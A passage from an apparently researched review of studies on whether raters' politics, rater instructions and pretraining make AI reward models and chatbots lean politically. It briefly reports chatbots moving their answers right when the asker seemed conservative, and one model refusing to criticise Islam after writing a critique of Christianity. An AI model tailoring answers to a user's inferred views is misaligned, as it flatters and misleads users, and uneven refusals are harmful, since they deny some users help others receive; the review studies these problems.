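"Side" means a participant's position on that issue, not their party. Many people were on the liberal side of one issue and the conservative side of another. Views on labour unions and the death penalty, for instance, were only loosely related to whether someone was liberal or conservative in general, so a company that knew only its raters' party would predict their labels on those issues poorly.

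Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so these are not preference labels either. But they suggest that raters choosing between the two one-sided answers would usually pick their own side's, so a company's labels would depend heavily on which side had more raters.

The balanced answer would be harder to displace, because each side approved of it almost as much as of its own. If a share L of the raters are on the liberal side, the average approval of the two answers is

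liberal perspective: 0.47 + 0.28 × L

balanced: 0.68 + 0.01 × L

The liberal answer overtakes the balanced one only when L passes about 0.78. The same threshold applies to the conservative answer if conservatives dominate. With preference labels, which don't record how strong a preference is, the threshold could be lower.

Balanced answers did much worse on some issues. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. After reading a balanced answer, one participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

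The wording of the question also mattered. On average, participants rated balanced answers at most 2% less fair than answers from their own side. Asking raters which response is fairer might therefore favour balanced answers more than asking which one they prefer.

### Who finds a response toxic or caring?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings from people with different politics. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five scales, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

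All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. One asked why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers chose an uncensored open model to write the responses so that raters would see some bad ones. Sometimes they gave the model no instructions, and sometimes they told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality.

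For each scale, a regression compared conservatives with liberals while holding country, gender, age and ethnicity constant. An odds ratio above 1 means that conservatives tended to give higher ratings:

| Scale | Odds ratio, conservatives against liberals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 | 0.006 |
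| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.01 |

The abstract of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* reports that conservatives rated responses 27.9% higher than liberals did on emotional awareness, but the regression tables in the 2025 extended version give 27.9% for sensitivity and 27.1% for emotional awareness. Both figures are differences in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that a response was sensitive, an otherwise similar conservative would have a chance of about 56%.

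The evidence for these two gaps is moderate. Testing five scales raises the odds of finding a gap by chance on at least one of them, so a strict correction would require p-values below 0.01. The result for sensitivity meets that threshold, and the result for emotional awareness is borderline.

The lack of a statistically significant political gap on toxicity also doesn't rule one out. The estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.79 to 1.12. If liberals had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, the chance for conservatives could be from about 44% to 53%. By comparison, the gender gap was clear, with men having 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating.

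Political gaps in opposite directions could also cancel out and produce a null result, as might have happened in Sap's data. Conservatives may have found some responses less toxic than liberals did and others more toxic. The regression allowed for average differences between the five sets of instructions, but it estimated a single political gap across all of them. It therefore can't show whether conservatives rated every kind of response higher for emotional awareness or mainly those written in the voice of a Republican.

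Only 208 participants were conservative, compared with 587 liberals and 300 in the centre. The study also placed Americans and Germans on the same liberal-to-conservative scale, although the labels don't mean quite the same thing in both countries.

A rater's politics did little to predict how they would rate a response. Raters who shared the same politics often disagreed about the same response. On toxicity, agreement beyond chance was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

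### Training on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues next fine-tuned seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings of emotional awareness. They trained one version of each model on liberals' ratings and another on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. They used DPO, which needs pairs of responses, so they treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each new response 1 if it was emotionally aware and 0 if it was not. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware responses in every 100. The two versions did not differ significantly in toxicity.

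Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. These results are compatible because training depends on which responses a group rates above others, not on how high its ratings are overall. Conservatives may have given their highest ratings to responses that GPT-4o-mini did not rate as emotionally aware.

The way the pairs were made may have added noise. Each participant saw five responses drawn at random from 1,761, so few people would have rated two responses to the same prompt. Most pairs probably combined ratings from different people, so differences in how strict those people were would not have cancelled out.

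The result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average. Random mistakes would make the two versions look more alike than they were. But GPT-4o-mini's scoring might consistently fit the liberal raters' idea of emotional awareness better than the conservative raters' idea, which could create a gap or widen one.

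The result is therefore evidence that the two groups' ratings produced somewhat different models, but not that liberals' ratings produced better ones. The researchers could have tested this by asking new liberal and conservative raters to judge both models. Conservatives might have found the model trained on conservatives' ratings more caring.

Damage to the models' general ability probably doesn't explain the gap. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the liberal-trained version did better for four of the seven models and the conservative-trained version for the other three.

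### Does keeping disagreement help?

A typical response in this dataset had about three raters, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning those ratings into training data to make models less toxic. GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the table shows how far the score fell after fine-tuning.

| Method | What it keeps | Fall in toxicity |
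|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's judgement, as separate examples | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| Random selection | One rater's judgement | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that every rater rated the same | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that preserving disagreement works best, reducing toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. But preserving disagreement also gives the model more data, because it keeps all 5,475 toxicity ratings. Merging them into one rating per response leaves 1,761, and requiring full consensus would leave only about 260. The researchers matched the number of ratings when they compared liberals with conservatives, but they don't report doing so for this comparison.

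Dataset size could easily explain why full consensus did so badly, but not the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both produce one rating per response. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it used roughly a third as many and merged the disagreement into one number.

Majority voting may have done badly because there was often no majority. Three people choosing from five options can easily give three different answers, and the method then picks one of them at random. This would explain why it did hardly better than using one rater's judgement. The comparison is a good reason to avoid majority votes with three raters and a five-point scale, but weak evidence that training data should show who disagreed. Lower toxicity is also only one goal, and a model could reach it without representing the raters' different views any better.

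### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger political contrast by simulating the raters. It used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, from which one can calculate how Democrats and Republicans answered each question. The models were trained on the 500 questions on which the parties differed most.

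For each survey question, a language model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the available options. Fifty simulated raters then judged the answers. Simulated Democrats preferred an answer that chose the option most popular among real Democrats and rejected one that chose the least popular option. Simulated Republicans did the same based on each option's popularity among real Republicans. One copy of the model learned by DPO from raters who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another learned from the reverse mix.

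Both copies then answered 160 new questions, again chosen for their large party gaps. The table shows how often the two copies gave different answers. The stronger training used two passes through the data instead of one and a learning rate three times as high.

| Base model | Different answers, stronger training (average of five runs) | Different answers, weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
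| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The strength of training mattered as much as the raters' politics. With weaker training, the same feedback changed only about five or six of the 160 answers.

Two copies could also give different answers without either answer being more Democratic or Republican. Törnberg and colleagues therefore gave each answer a political margin, the share of Democrats who chose that option minus the share of Republicans who did:

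m = s(Democrats) − s(Republicans)

An option's margin is the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did, so an option chosen by 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans has a margin of 0.4. For all three models, the copy trained mainly by simulated Democrats had the higher average margin in every run. If the direction were random, five runs would have a 1 in 32 chance of all coming out this way.

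The average gap in margins was small, however. The researchers later based a simulation on their training results, and its settings imply gaps of about 0.02 to 0.05. Many of the copies' disagreements must therefore have been between options with similar party support, or have cancelled out because they went in opposite political directions. The 41% figure measures how often two copies of Qwen disagreed, not how far apart they were politically.

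### How realistic were the simulated raters?

The simulated raters were far more predictable than real partisans. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answered yes to a two-option question, every simulated Democrat would prefer yes and every simulated Republican would prefer no. Yes would then win 90% of the comparisons in a dataset with 90% Democratic raters and 10% in one with 90% Republican raters.

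If the raters had instead answered as real members of each party do, the shares would be

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42%

In this example, the simulation widens the gap between yes and no answers from 16 points to 80. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between the two answers would be about 0.3 with the realistic raters and about 2.2 with the simulated ones, so the simulation makes the political signal roughly seven times as strong. The training questions also had unusually large party gaps, and few companies are likely to have workforces that are 90% from one party.

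Törnberg and colleagues present the design as a stress test and acknowledge that it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in commercial models. It is still a useful test of whether DPO can turn political feedback into political differences on new questions. However, the test questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, and all were multiple choice. The experiment didn't measure how the two copies would differ on other requests a real user might make, such as help writing a letter to a senator.

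Some of the differences may also come from randomness in training. No two copies in the main experiment were trained on the same political mix, so it doesn't show how often two copies would disagree by chance. A smaller experiment on pooling, described below, gives a rough idea of that rate.

### Topics left out of training

If feedback on taxes also changed a model's answers about immigration, a company could not keep its raters' politics from influencing the model just by leaving a few sensitive topics out of its preference data. To test for this kind of spread, Törnberg and colleagues divided the questions into four areas: foreign policy, the economy and welfare, democratic government and the media, and cultural issues such as immigration. They removed one area from the training data, trained the copies on the other three, and tested them only on the missing one.

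The two copies of Qwen still gave different answers to 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with a different prompt format. The political gap between them was also from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths as large as it had been after training on all four areas. So for Qwen, most of the effect did not depend on training on the topic.

The other models were less consistent. Mistral's answers shifted reliably in the expected direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often disagreed with each other, but the political direction of the differences varied with the topic and the prompt. The foreign policy test had only eight usable questions, so one changed answer would move its result by more than 12 percentage points.

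The results suggest that feedback on one political topic can change answers on others, at least in some small models. This may be because the models had already learned from their original training text which opinions tend to go together. Rewarding conservative answers on welfare could then also make the answers that often appear alongside them more likely.

### What happens when the feedback is pooled?

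In a further experiment with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Törnberg and colleagues replaced part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback based on the whole survey population. The more they replaced, the more alike the copies became:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
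| 100% | 3.8% |

The political gap between the copies fell from 0.057 to 0.009. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is steep and steady enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

The last row is also the closest substitute for the missing control. At 100%, both copies were trained on ratings from the same population, though with separate random draws of raters. They still differed on about six of the 160 questions. If that rate is typical, training randomness accounts for only a small part of the 31.9%. But the rate may not apply to the main experiment, which used larger models and different training settings.

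By contrast, more feedback from the same audience increased disagreement between the copies, from 20.6% with 10 simulated raters per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The questions and the political mix stayed the same, so the extra labels only repeated the existing political lean.

A model can also learn to vary its answers according to who is asking. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained models on an even mix of feedback and stated each simulated rater's party in the prompt. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4%. Each model had only one run, so the contrast needs confirming, but the test shows that evenly mixed feedback doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same answers.

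### Do partisans choose different AI systems?

These experiments assume that some models get most of their feedback from supporters of one party. That could happen without any company choosing partisan raters if Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots and each company trains on its own users' feedback.

Törnberg and colleagues draw on a companion experiment by Heseltine and others, in which 1,884 Americans judged outputs from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one, even though the later task paid people for accurate answers.

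Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either brand names or neutral labels. Judging from the paper's figures, about 77% returned when they could see the names and about 65% when they couldn't. Reputation seems to explain only part of people's loyalty.

To explore what could follow, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users tended to choose models close to their own views. After each round, a model's position z changed according to

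new z = z + η × (f − z) − λ × z

Here f is the average feedback from the model's users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly the company pulls the model back to the centre. If a model's audience stayed the same, its position would settle at

z = f × η / (η + λ)

With the main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a model whose users average 0.3 would settle at 0.25. Raising λ to 0.05 would lower that to 0.15. The simulation also lets the audience change, so a model that starts slightly to the right attracts more conservative users, whose feedback moves it further right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, so that each no longer learned from its own users, the models mostly stopped drifting apart.

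Whether the differences between models grow or shrink in the simulations depends heavily on how politically different people think the models are, which the companion experiment did not measure. Plausible values made the differences grow in some simulations and shrink in others. The main simulation used a value near the upper end of the plausible range, which favours growth. Nobody has tested whether real users would notice the differences that partisan feedback produced in the trained copies, or switch models because of them.

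Some companies might offer politically different models on purpose. Hall told Stanford GSB that this could make people feel less coerced, because no single company would be dictating values to everyone. He also questioned whether it would be good for people to hear only what they already believe. If companies did this, they would want their raters to differ from other companies' raters, and pooling everyone's feedback would undo the intended differences between the models.

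### Can neutral feedback carry political views?

All the feedback in Törnberg's experiments was about political and social questions, but most preference data is about other things, such as recipes, code and travel plans. A rater's politics could still influence the model if liberals and conservatives preferred different styles of answer, and if training on those styles also changed the model's political answers.

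One small exploratory experiment compared raters by nationality instead of party. The researchers used ratings from PRISM, which has raters from many countries, and took conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. For each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), they made about 600 preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scored responses and used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on these pairs.

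They then compared each copy's answers to international opinion surveys with the answers people in each country had given. The neutral feedback did not seem to carry national opinions, which should have made each copy match its own country best. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. The British copy even matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the Chilean copy did.

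The researchers also calculated an "own-country advantage" by comparing how well each copy matched its own country with how well it matched the other three. The US and UK copies had advantages of about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican copies had disadvantages of 0.033 and 0.016. We can learn little about the feedback from these numbers, because any copy would match the US and the UK better. All the confidence intervals also included zero.

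The feedback had only a small effect on the copies' writing style. Only three of 22 style features differed reliably between them. The US copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK copy used more question marks. A classifier that used all 22 features to tell American from British outputs was right 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 outputs came from the US copy.

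The experiment doesn't rule out transfer from neutral feedback. The model was very small and there were few preference pairs. The UK copy also generally did better than the others, which suggests that differences in data quality may have obscured any national effect. Country is a poor substitute for party, too. Americans disagree about politics, so the average American rater may not have a distinctive political style for a model to learn.

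Another finding has made the idea seem more plausible, but its mechanism probably doesn't apply to human raters. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could acquire another model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other model had written. They did not see the effect when the two models had different base models, and human raters have no base model in common with the model they help train.

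Ali and colleagues found that training on liberals' or conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness changed a model's emotional awareness but not its toxicity. Both scales concerned the same gender-related responses, so an effect should spread between them more easily than from recipes to immigration policy. A direct test would need raters whose politics are known to give preference labels on everyday requests. PRISM can't provide this because it doesn't record participants' positions on political issues.

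## Do existing reward models lean politically, and did raters cause it?

Researchers can measure a finished reward model's political lean without knowing anything about its raters. Finding the cause is harder, because developers seldom publish how their raters vote and usually build the reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of political text. A left lean could therefore come from the raters, the underlying language model, or something else.

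### Two ways to measure a lean

One method uses pairs of statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The reward model scores every statement, and its lean is

lean = (average score, left − average score, right) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among statements on the same side. Dividing by it makes models with different scoring scales easier to compare. If left-leaning statements average 0.6, right-leaning ones average 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the lean is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random left-leaning statement would outscore a random right-leaning one about 64% of the time.

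The other method uses opinion surveys. The reward model scores each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

Researchers then compare these shares with the answers of real groups. Suppose the options are "good", "neither" and "bad", with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The shares are about 58%, 21% and 21%. If a group's answers split 30%, 30% and 40%, turning one set of shares into the other means moving answers by an average of 0.46 steps along the scale. The most they could move is two steps, so agreement is

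1 − 0.46 / 2 = 0.77

The survey method identifies the group whose spread of answers most resembles the reward model's scores, but that group isn't always on the side that gets higher scores in the paired statements.

### Left-leaning scores, even after training on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used the first method. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. All three released reward models they tested gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but the three also differed in training data and methods.

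Liberal raters could explain that result. To see whether a lean could arise without preference labels, the researchers trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that had only been pretrained to predict text. They trained each size separately on four datasets: science questions, claims drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to attract false answers, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones.

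This training used no human preferences between responses, so raters' politics can't fully explain why reward models lean left. Fulay and colleagues also checked the factual data for political content. They found it in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training.

They then considered whether the models had learned accidental patterns in wording. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a model might score both lower. A much simpler model that used only short word sequences showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, but not on the other three datasets. The source of the lean remains unexplained.

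The 12 results are not independent, because all the models came from one family and judged the same statements. The paper also doesn't describe a control in which the true and false labels were shuffled. If reward models trained on shuffled labels also leaned left, the lean would probably come from Pythia or from the wording of the test statements, since GPT-3.5 might write more persuasively for one side. Even if part of the lean can arise without raters, liberal raters might still have added to it in the released models.

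### The topics where the lean reverses

The lean varied by topic. For each topic, the paper reports how far the gap in scores between right- and left-leaning statements differed from a baseline gap. The table adds that difference to the baseline gap for some topics. The result is negative where left-leaning statements scored higher and positive where right-leaning ones did.

| Topic | Released reward models | Models trained on facts |
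|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different scoring scales, so sizes are comparable only within a column. Both sets of models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, but only the fact-trained models did so on the death penalty. The right lean on taxation is uncertain for the released models, because the reported errors imply that +0.13 is only about one standard error from zero.

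These reversals make it less convincing that liberal raters simply caused the lean, since such raters would presumably favour the left on taxes too. They also make it harder to argue that the models lean left because the facts favour the left. Science questions and Wikipedia claims give little reason to score support for the death penalty above opposition to it. Something in Pythia's original training text or in the test statements seems a likelier source.

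### Why did a survey comparison point to the South?

A result from the survey method seems to conflict with this one. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven released reward models to score the answers to 493 questions from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew surveys. The scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The South votes more Republican than the rest of the country, so one might expect a left-leaning model to match other regions better.

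For each model, Elle also ranked the groups by how closely the model agreed with them, then compared the rankings between models. The average correlation was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 for political parties, where 1 means identical rankings. The models therefore seemed to be biased towards the same groups, even though some matched survey opinion much better overall than others.

The choice of reward models probably doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies tested UltraRM-13B. The questions explain more, because every pair in Fulay's test pitted one political side against the other, whereas the Pew questions also cover topics like personal relationships and whether robots will take over people's jobs. A model could favour the left on climate change and still match Southerners better on average across all 493 questions.

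The survey method may also make a model with weak preferences look closest to people with no shared opinion, even when it favours the same answer as another group. Suppose the three scores in the earlier example were 0.1, 0 and 0. The model would still favour "good", but the shares would be nearly equal, at 36%, 32% and 32%. Its agreement would be 0.98 with an evenly split group and only 0.72 with a group in which 70% answered "good", 20% "neither" and 10% "bad".

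This could help explain why people who named a party other than the main ones ranked well in Elle's study, while people with more extreme ideologies ranked poorly. It would also fit the results for region and education if Southerners and less educated people gave more evenly spread answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

The correlation of 0.83 for parties doesn't show that the models agreed about which of the two main parties they were closer to, because there were only four groups to rank: Republicans, Democrats, independents and people who chose something else. Two models could agree on first and second place, rank Democrats and Republicans third and fourth in opposite orders, and still have a correlation of 0.8.

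Survey comparisons can detect a left lean when they compare the two parties directly. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) applied a similar distance measure to six chatbots' answers. Each chatbot's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of the questions. But the answers moved right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican.

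These were finished chatbots, not reward models, so they don't resolve the conflict. Running both methods on the same reward models, with the same partisan questions, would show how much of the conflict comes from the difference in method. For now, the paired statements are better evidence of whether reward models lean left or right, and Elle's rankings are better evidence that different reward models tend to resemble the same groups.

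### The same preference data on different models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models trained on the same labels differ in their values, so raters' preferences aren't all that shapes those values. The researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer.

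One developer used the same preference data to build two reward models, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom". Ten leading reward models showed a similar pattern across 54 prompts. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations.

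To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma with the same settings and preference data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. With a set of about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

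That figure may not apply to other models or values. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 comparisons. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from other developers still had a striking gap after more than 630,000. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the underlying model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

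The Llama and Gemma models in the training experiment had already been trained to follow instructions, so earlier raters could have influenced them. But the researchers found the same difference in versions that had only been pretrained, which makes the pretraining text a more likely source, though the experiment can't show which text was responsible.

The study measured broad values rather than party politics. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists have linked care and fairness more closely with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more closely with conservatives, so neither family was consistently closer to one political side. The experiment shows that an underlying model's values can survive preference training, but it does not show that those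 values explain a left lean.

### Does the political lean come from pretraining?

Evidence about politics is mixed. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the text used to train several open language models. All the datasets leaned left, and the stances in them correlated strongly with the models' stances. Most models already showed these stances before post-training. The correlation can't show that the text caused the models' stances, but the timing suggests that raters didn't create them.

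Other studies find that most of the shift comes after pretraining. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models leaned right after pretraining and moved left after fine-tuning. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises research in which models were often fairly neutral after pretraining and further left after learning to follow instructions. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared the attitudes to countries of models from seven developers before and after the later stages of training. At six of the seven, those stages moved the model towards the developer's own country or region.

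Despite that title, a shift after pretraining may not be due to raters, because the later stages also include example answers, AI feedback and the company's own rules. A company might choose examples that reflect its country's views, even if it hired raters from all over the world.

Research on other kinds of bias suggests that training stages may affect bias differently. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between two models and found that their cognitive biases mostly stayed with the original model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training stages. Deeper biases stayed close to their level after pretraining, while shallower ones kept growing. The total share of biased results rose from 35.8% after training on example answers to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning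 with verifiable rewards. Raters are unlikely to have caused the final rise, because that last stage used no preference labels.

Preference data still matter. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with the choices of different groups in PRISM. Two of the reward models were built on Mistral 7B but trained on different preference data. The gap between the religious groups each agreed with most and least was 14.9 percentage points for one and 9.9 for the other. This comparison can't isolate the effect of raters' politics, because PRISM doesn't record party and the datasets may have differed in their prompts and responses as well as their raters.

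### Instructions that tell raters what to prefer

A company can also shape the labels through its written instructions. Business Insider reported in February 2025, in *Inside Grok's war on woke*, that Elon Musk's company xAI gave the people who rated its chatbot Grok a document warning them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", along with examples of good and bad answers.

One example asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The sample reply said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document classed the reply as a violation of the company's principles, because the answer should have been "a hard yes". A rater who found the added context helpful would have had to mark the reply down to follow the document.

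Not every instruction favoured the right. The document included an instruction to be unbiased and praise for a reply that criticised the "one-drop rule", the old American idea that any African ancestor made a person Black. But four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to favour right-wing beliefs heavily, and one thought the company's process was designed to filter out left-leaning raters. If so, any effect of the instructions would be hard to separate from the effect of the raters' own politics.

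Apple's case is less clear. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes documents Politico had seen from Transperfect, a contractor with about 200 people in Barcelona working on Apple's AI. New guidelines in March 2025 added diversity policies, vaccines and elections to a list of sensitive topics and removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Apple denied that its approach had changed and said it updates the topics regularly. Transperfect also denied the claims and said none of the more than 70 updates in the past year had changed any policy.

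Neither report measured whether the labels changed, but instructions could have a large effect because every rater receives them. In the earlier example, stress shifted the overall result by only 3 percentage points because it affected a fifth of the labels. An instruction with the same effect on every rater would shift it by 15 points, whatever the raters' own politics.

Grok's results at least fit this explanation. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight chatbots in role-play scenarios, and seven leaned left. Grok averaged slightly to the right, but its scores varied so much that the average was not statistically distinguishable from neutral. The instructions may have contributed, but so could other parts of Grok's training, which xAI also controls.

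### A comparison that could separate the causes

The choice of prompts could also make a reward model lean left, even if no rater preferred left-wing politics. For instance, if a dataset contains many hateful questions about minorities, raters from both parties might prefer the polite refusals, and the reward model might learn to give some right-leaning statements lower scores as well.

Starling, one of the seven reward models in Elle's study, learned from AI feedback instead of human preference labels. If its group rankings closely matched the others', human raters would look less important as a cause, but the average correlations don't show how well Starling matched. The AI that supplied the feedback may also have learned from human raters.

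Separating these causes would require training many reward models and changing one thing at a time:

| What changes, with everything else the same | What a change in lean would suggest |
|---|---|
| Democratic or Republican raters | Raters' politics matter |
| Neutral or political instructions, assigned at random | Instructions matter |
| A different set of prompts and responses | The choice of material matters |
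| A different underlying model | Earlier training matters |
| An AI judge in place of the human raters | The source of the labels matters |
| Shuffled labels in place of real ones | The lean depends on what the labels contain |

The most useful comparison would vary both the raters and the underlying models. Democrats and Republicans would label the same pairs of responses under the same instructions, and researchers would train two different underlying models on each group's labels. All four reward models would then score the same matched political statements, preferably ones written by people.

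Suppose, with invented figures, that the leans came out like this, with positive numbers meaning left:

| Underlying model | Democratic raters | Republican raters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In this example, switching from Republican to Democratic raters would add 0.2 to the lean, and switching from the second underlying model to the first would add 0.3, so the underlying model would matter more than the raters' party. All four models would lean left, even those with Republican labels, so replacing one group of raters with the other would not remove the lean.

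Christian and colleagues changed the underlying model, and other researchers have trained models on partisan feedback, but none of these experiments trained each underlying model on each kind of feedback and tested the resulting reward models on matched political statements. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports several contributing causes but doesn't show how much of the lean comes from each.

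### Training for consistency without raters

A company may be able to reduce a political bias without knowing its cause. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat similar requests from opposing political sides similarly, using AI judges instead of human preference labels. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but when then asked to criticise Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticism of particular laws and movements.

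For each training topic, an AI model first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to serve as reference points. An AI judge placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward for a 3. It also scored how helpful the answer was, and the two parts were multiplied:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, a perfectly balanced but useless answer earns nothing. If they were added, the model could earn some reward just by refusing every political question. For a separate set of prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

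Phan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B, an open model, with about 1,000 prompts in total. A different AI judge, GPT-5.5, then assessed the results. In the table, higher scores are better:

| Model | Similar tone and framing for both sides | Helpfulness on political requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
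| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The paper calls the second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages how helpful the answers are, so a model that was very helpful to one side and half as helpful to the other could get the same score as one that was moderately helpful to both. A separate test, which uses differently worded requests, gives better evidence of even treatment because it measures whether a model helps or refuses both sides alike. Qwen's score on that test rose from 82% to 98%, higher than any of the leading models in the comparison.

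The method also moves the political judgement from raters to the people and models that choose the topics and write the reference answers. If the left-leaning reference answer is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint will be too far right, and the trained model will learn to treat that midpoint as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked the quality of their reference answers but did not test any that people had written and labelled. GPT-5.5 produced the reported scores, so the results don't show whether Democrats and Republicans would find the new answers more balanced.

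## Is feedback from ordinary users more exposed to mood and politics?

Chatbot users rate answers without the written instructions that paid raters get, and they choose when to rate. A tenant furious with the landlord over a withheld deposit can press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither. Users probably click most often when an answer has pleased or annoyed them, which can give mood and politics more influence over their feedback.

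Users also give a thumbs-up to one response at a time, so their feedback includes the effect of a generally bad mood, which a side-by-side comparison would remove. Users who see two responses still choose whether to answer.

### What companies say they do with the clicks

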